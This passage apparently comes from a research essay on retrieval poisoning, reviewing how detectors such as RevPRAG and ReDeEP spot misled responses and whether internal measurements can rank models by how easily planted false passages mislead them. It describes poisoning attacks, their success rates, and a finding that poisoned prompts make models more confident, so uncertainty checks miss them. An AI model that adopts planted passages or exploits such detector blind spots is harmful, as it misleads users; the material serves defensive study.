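The distance might still predict how far a model's ASR falls when the prompt includes an instruction to distrust the passages. GPT-5.2 and Mistral-7B responded very differently to such an instruction. Testing this would require measuring both the distance, on a common scale, and the drop in ASR for each model across several families.

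### Detecting a misled response

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning itself in *RevPRAG*. They recorded the internal states of five models across all layers at the last token of the prompt. Some prompts had accurate passages and led to the right answer, and others had poisoned passages and led to the attacker's answer. They trained a small neural network to distinguish the two kinds of recording, then used it to classify each new recording by finding the most similar labelled example.

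It detected 97% to 99% of poisoned responses in all five models, on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of correct responses. The models ranged from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama2-13B.

These results say nothing about how often each model is misled. The detection rate is

$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{misled}),$$

which counts only questions on which the attack succeeded. A model misled on 10 questions out of 100 and one misled on 90 could both have a detection rate of 98%.

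The training data also include no cases in which a model reads a poisoned passage and still answers correctly, though these would be the most informative. Without them, the detector could succeed by recognising poisoned text in the prompt, whether or not the model is about to accept it. Comparing recordings from resisted and successful attacks would show whether they contain a sign that the model accepts the text.

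Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured reliance on context and on stored knowledge separately. Their context score has four steps:

1. For each attention head and each word of the response, find the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention.
2. Average the final-layer states of those tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between that average and the state of the response word. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
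4. Average the result over the response.

The stored-knowledge score applies the logit lens before and after each feed-forward block and measures how much the block changes the predicted words. A response gets a high hallucination score if the later feed-forward blocks contribute a lot and the copying heads have low context scores. With weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to labelled responses, the score for each word is

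$$H = \alpha \sum (\text{stored-knowledge scores}) - \beta \sum (\text{context scores}).$$

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled RAG responses, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.82 for three Llama models. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying the relevant feed-forward blocks also changed the models' predictions more than doing the same to other components, so the link is at least partly causal.

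But *ReDeEP* assumes that the retrieved text is accurate. If a planted passage gives 24 episodes and the model copies 24, the context scores should be high and the response should count as faithful. The paper also proposes a correction that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward blocks when the hallucination score is high. With a poisoned prompt, that correction would presumably make the attacker's answer more likely.

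Scores of this kind can be computed in a different model from the one that wrote the response. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed ReDeEP's scores inside Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a classifier on them to find unsupported answers about financial reports. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 74.7 on Qwen's own answers and 75.4 on answers by GPT-4.1-mini.

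The classifier must therefore be detecting how well an answer fits its source, which any model can measure to some extent. This makes the score useful for checking closed models, but it can't explain what GPT-4.1-mini does differently from Qwen. The components that produce the score may also differ between model families. In Llama2-7B, the attention heads whose context scores best separated truthful from hallucinated responses tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41), but *InterpDetect* found no such link in Qwen3-0.6B.

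An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong, so some detectors look for wrong answers rather than unfaithful ones. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) combined four kinds of internal signal in Qwen3.5-9B and reached an AUC of 0.93 on questions with retrieved passages, compared with 0.66 for ReDeEP's stored-knowledge score on the same answers. They present this as a way to predict correctness, not as an account of where the model computes it.

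A measurement can help detect poisoned prompts even if it doesn't explain why they work. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was more confident in its responses to poisoned prompts than to clean ones, and more consistent when it answered repeatedly. An operator who checked only for uncertain or inconsistent answers would miss such attacks.

### Why good detectors don't rank models

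A detector's AUC measures how well its scores order the responses of one model. The AUC stays the same if every score for that model rises by the same amount, so it doesn't reflect how high the model's scores are overall, which would be needed to rank models against each other.

Suppose a detector gives model A's misled responses a score of 9 and its other responses 7, while model B's misled responses get 4 and its others get 2. The detector's AUC is 1 within each model. If A is misled on 10% of questions and B on 80%, the average scores are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.2 for A and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 for B. Ranking the models by average score would suggest that A is easier to mislead, although B is misled eight times as often.

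ReDeEP's scores don't have a common scale across models. Cosine similarities depend on how a model's states are spread out, which varies between models, and the logit lens works better in some models than in others.

None of these studies compares an internal measurement with how readily different models adopt false passages:

| Study | What it measured | What it predicted | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
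| Minder and colleagues | Distance between two instructions along a direction | Obeying instructions about context | Configuration of one model |
| *RevPRAG* | States at the last token of the prompt | Whether a response is poisoned | Response |
| *ReDeEP* | Reliance on context and on stored knowledge | Whether a response departs from accurate text | Response |
| *InterpDetect* | ReDeEP's scores, in a small model | Whether a response is unsupported | Response |
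| *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* | Four kinds of internal signal | Whether an answer is wrong | Response |

### Distinguishing false passages and still believing them

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing models, because it reports both an internal result and the effect of false passages for the same four models. The researchers started with 6,557 TriviaQA questions and the documents that supply the answers. They then had a language model create a false version of each document by replacing every reference to the right answer with a wrong answer.

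Their internal measure adapts ReDeEP's two scores:

$$\Psi = \text{context score} - \lambda \times \text{stored-knowledge score}.$$

They tested how often Ψ was higher with the true document than with the false one. Here are the results in per cent, with a column added for accuracy with the false document as a share of accuracy with no document:

| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, false document | Share kept | Ψ higher with true document |
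|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8 | 35.8 | 51 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1 | 31.4 | 51 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 33.2 | 59 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5 | 30.1 | 69 | 75.9 |

The models' internal states could usually be used to tell true documents from false ones, yet the false ones still cut accuracy by 13 to 35 percentage points. Asking the models how confident they were worked far worse. It separated the documents on only about 20% of questions, although equal confidence counted as a failure. The researchers note a similar gap for irrelevant documents and conclude that recognising a bad context is not enough to produce the right answer.

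Saying that a model "recognises" false documents may be too strong. Ψ compares two runs, one with the true document and one with the false one, whereas a model under attack has only one prompt. The difference between the runs could also arise because the true document agrees with the model's memory, even if the model has not detected that the false one is unreliable.

The researchers don't test whether models with a higher internal score resist better, but the table allows a rough calculation. The last column has a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy when the model is given the false document. Closed-book accuracy has a stronger correlation, 0.86, and can be measured without access to the models' internals. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of 0.95 with only four models.

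Four models are too few to show whether the correlation holds after adjusting for what each model already knows. Two reasonable adjustments give conflicting results. Dividing each model's accuracy with the false document by its closed-book accuracy, as in the "share kept" column, changes the correlation from 0.77 to −0.08. Removing the linear effect of closed-book accuracy from both variables instead gives 0.99, which is still below the 0.997 that this calculation requires for statistical significance at the 5% level.

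Which model looks most gullible also depends on the adjustment. Qwen 2.5 3B had the lowest accuracy with false documents but kept the largest share of its original accuracy, because it answered the fewest questions correctly to begin with. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for attack success rate (ASR), because a wrong answer may not be the planted one.

Ψ has two further problems as a measure for ranking models. The researchers chose λ separately for each model so that the two scores had the same average over all the contexts. The average of Ψ is therefore zero in every model, which is harmless when comparing documents but hides any difference between models in their overall tendency to rely on context. The context score also did not apply to Gemma 2 9B's architecture, so the researchers left that model out of this part of the study.

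### How many models would it take?

To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, a correlation across *n* unrelated models must exceed

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n - 2 + t^2}},$$

where *t* is the critical value from Student's t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight models, *t* is 2.45 and the threshold is 2.45 / √(6 + 6.0) ≈ 0.71.

| Unrelated models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
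| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.36 |

The top row matters because only three of Zhurekbay and colleagues' eight models have open weights: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Three models are almost useless for testing a correlation. Even if a measurement passed the threshold with a few more models, the strength of the correlation would remain very uncertain. If a measurement correlated at 0.75 with ASR across eight models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.95. A study would need about 20 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

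Models from one family are not unrelated, because they usually share training data and methods. If a family has *m* models, and its members correlate at $\rho_x$ on the internal measurement and at $\rho_y$ on vulnerability, the effective number of models is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho_x \rho_y}.$$

Fouilhé and colleagues' 31 models come from four families, an average of 7.75 per family. If the correlation between models in the same family were 0.7 on both measures, the 31 models would provide about as much evidence as seven unrelated ones (31 / (1 + 6.75 × 0.49)). The threshold for a statistically significant correlation would then be 0.75 instead of 0.36. Adding five more sizes of Qwen would help far less than adding one model from each of five new families.

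A correlation can also be high for arithmetical reasons. In eight models, Jin and colleagues removed the attention heads that most harmed the stored answer. The rise in memory answers correlates at 0.94 with how often each model followed its context beforehand, far above the threshold of 0.71. This looks like evidence that the most easily misled models depend most on these heads.

But after the removal, every model answered from memory 86% to 98% of the time, so the size of the rise depended mostly on how often each model had answered from context before. That starting rate is part of both quantities, so they would correlate strongly even if the heads had nothing to do with the difference between models.

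### A fair test

A fair test would fix the measurement first. Researchers could develop it on a few model families, choosing the layer, the prompts and the method of scaling, and then publish the procedure before attacking any other families. One candidate is the score *s*, which places a model's ordinary state between its "ignore the context" and "follow the context" states. Another is the share of attention a planted passage receives, which Choudhary and colleagues designed to be comparable across models and questions.

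However, they measure attention from the finished response. A prediction should use attention measured from the prompt alone, before the model answers, and ideally on questions that were not used in the attack.

A flexible measurement should also outperform versions of itself built from meaningless labels. When Shih and colleagues exchanged values along two directions in Qwen2.5-7B instead of one, the effect on the model's choices roughly doubled. But pairs of directions learned from shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 attempts.

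The next step is to test whether the measurement predicts vulnerability in model families that were not used to choose it. Developing it on some Llama models and testing it on others would mainly show that models in the same family are similar. Every model should get the same planted passages among the same genuine ones, and a judge should count an attack as successful only if the response endorses the attacker's answer.

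The attacks should include at least plain assertions, denials, false updates and direct injections, with a separate result for each, because models rank differently from one type to another. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) has a design worth copying. For each medical question, it compares an added sentence that endorses a wrong option with one that offers evidence for the same option, so the result does not depend on which falsehood is easier to believe. The endorsement was more effective.

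Simple predictors should be tested alongside internal measurements. These include model size, closed-book accuracy and a short behavioural test, such as 50 questions with one planted passage each. The test's margin of error would be about 14 percentage points at most, which is small enough to distinguish the most easily misled models from the least.

*MisleadQA* (2026) suggests how to design such a test. It tests six models, each only on questions it answers correctly without context. On average, false contexts led the models to the planted answer on 75% of questions, and true contexts that didn't apply to the question did so on 29%. OLMo-2-13B was misled by about 77% of the false contexts, close to the average, but also by 73% of the true ones, compared with 16% to 26% for the other models. Its ASR on false contexts alone would not reveal that it follows nearly anything in the prompt.

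To see whether the internal measurement adds anything, let $y_i$ be the log-odds that held-out model *i* adopts a false passage. Let $b_i$ be the prediction from the simple predictors and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction with the internal measurement added. The improvement is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - b_i)^2}.$$

A value of 0.3 would mean the measurement removes 30% of the squared error that the simple predictors leave. Zero or less would mean it adds nothing.

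The short behavioural test will be hard to beat as a predictor for the kind of attack it contains, because it directly samples the outcome being predicted. An internal measurement has a better chance of doing so for kinds of attack the test omits. For example, a test made up of plain assertions would probably be poor at predicting whether a model obeys planted instructions.

### Which models could researchers use?

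Outside researchers can attack closed models and compare their behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they can't measure the models' internals unless the companies do it for them. Measurements from a smaller open model can't substitute, because for a given prompt they are the same whichever closed model is about to answer, and so can't distinguish GPT-4.1 from Claude.

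There are enough open models for a serious attempt to predict from internal measurements which are most easily misled. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used activation patching on nine models from three families: Gemma 2 up to 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 up to 72 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. The paper studied how models look up paired items in a text, not how they handle false claims, but it shows that such interventions are practical on several large models.

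Among stronger models, gpt-oss-120b is a natural choice. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* describes it as close to GPT-5.4 in capability, and its full reasoning is visible. Pereira and colleagues have already measured how easily it and Llama 4 Scout are misled, and Zhurekbay and colleagues have done the same for DeepSeek-V4-flash. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three of the models in *When Context Misleads*, may also be suitable because the companies that make them usually publish their models' weights.

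Mistral and OLMo bring the total to nine or ten families. If the models within each family were nearly interchangeable, the threshold would be about 0.65, so the test could detect a strong relationship but would probably miss a moderate one.

### Were the head studies meant to rank models?

Researchers who study attention heads could object that they never set out to rank models, so it is unfair to fault their work for failing to predict a quantity it doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how a model recalls a capital city when its prompt contains a false one, and the detection papers were about catching bad responses.

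As a defence of the papers, this is right, and since nobody seems to have run the test, the heads haven't failed it.

But anyone who raises this objection accepts that these papers don't explain why some models are easier to mislead than others. Some of the papers also make claims that give researchers a reason to compare models. Minder and colleagues, for example, suggest that a direction like theirs may be fundamental to many language models. If it is, researchers could reasonably ask whether its default setting differs between easily misled models and resistant ones.

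A more serious problem is that different models may be easy to mislead for different reasons. One might have learned few facts, another might favor documents over memory by default, and a third might copy too readily from whatever it attends to. If so, no single number would rank the models well, even if researchers understood each of them perfectly.

Combining several measurements would address this, but would require more models. A regression with three meaningless predictors and eight models explains 3/7 of the variance on average, or about 43%, by chance. With 31 unrelated models, it explains 10% on average.
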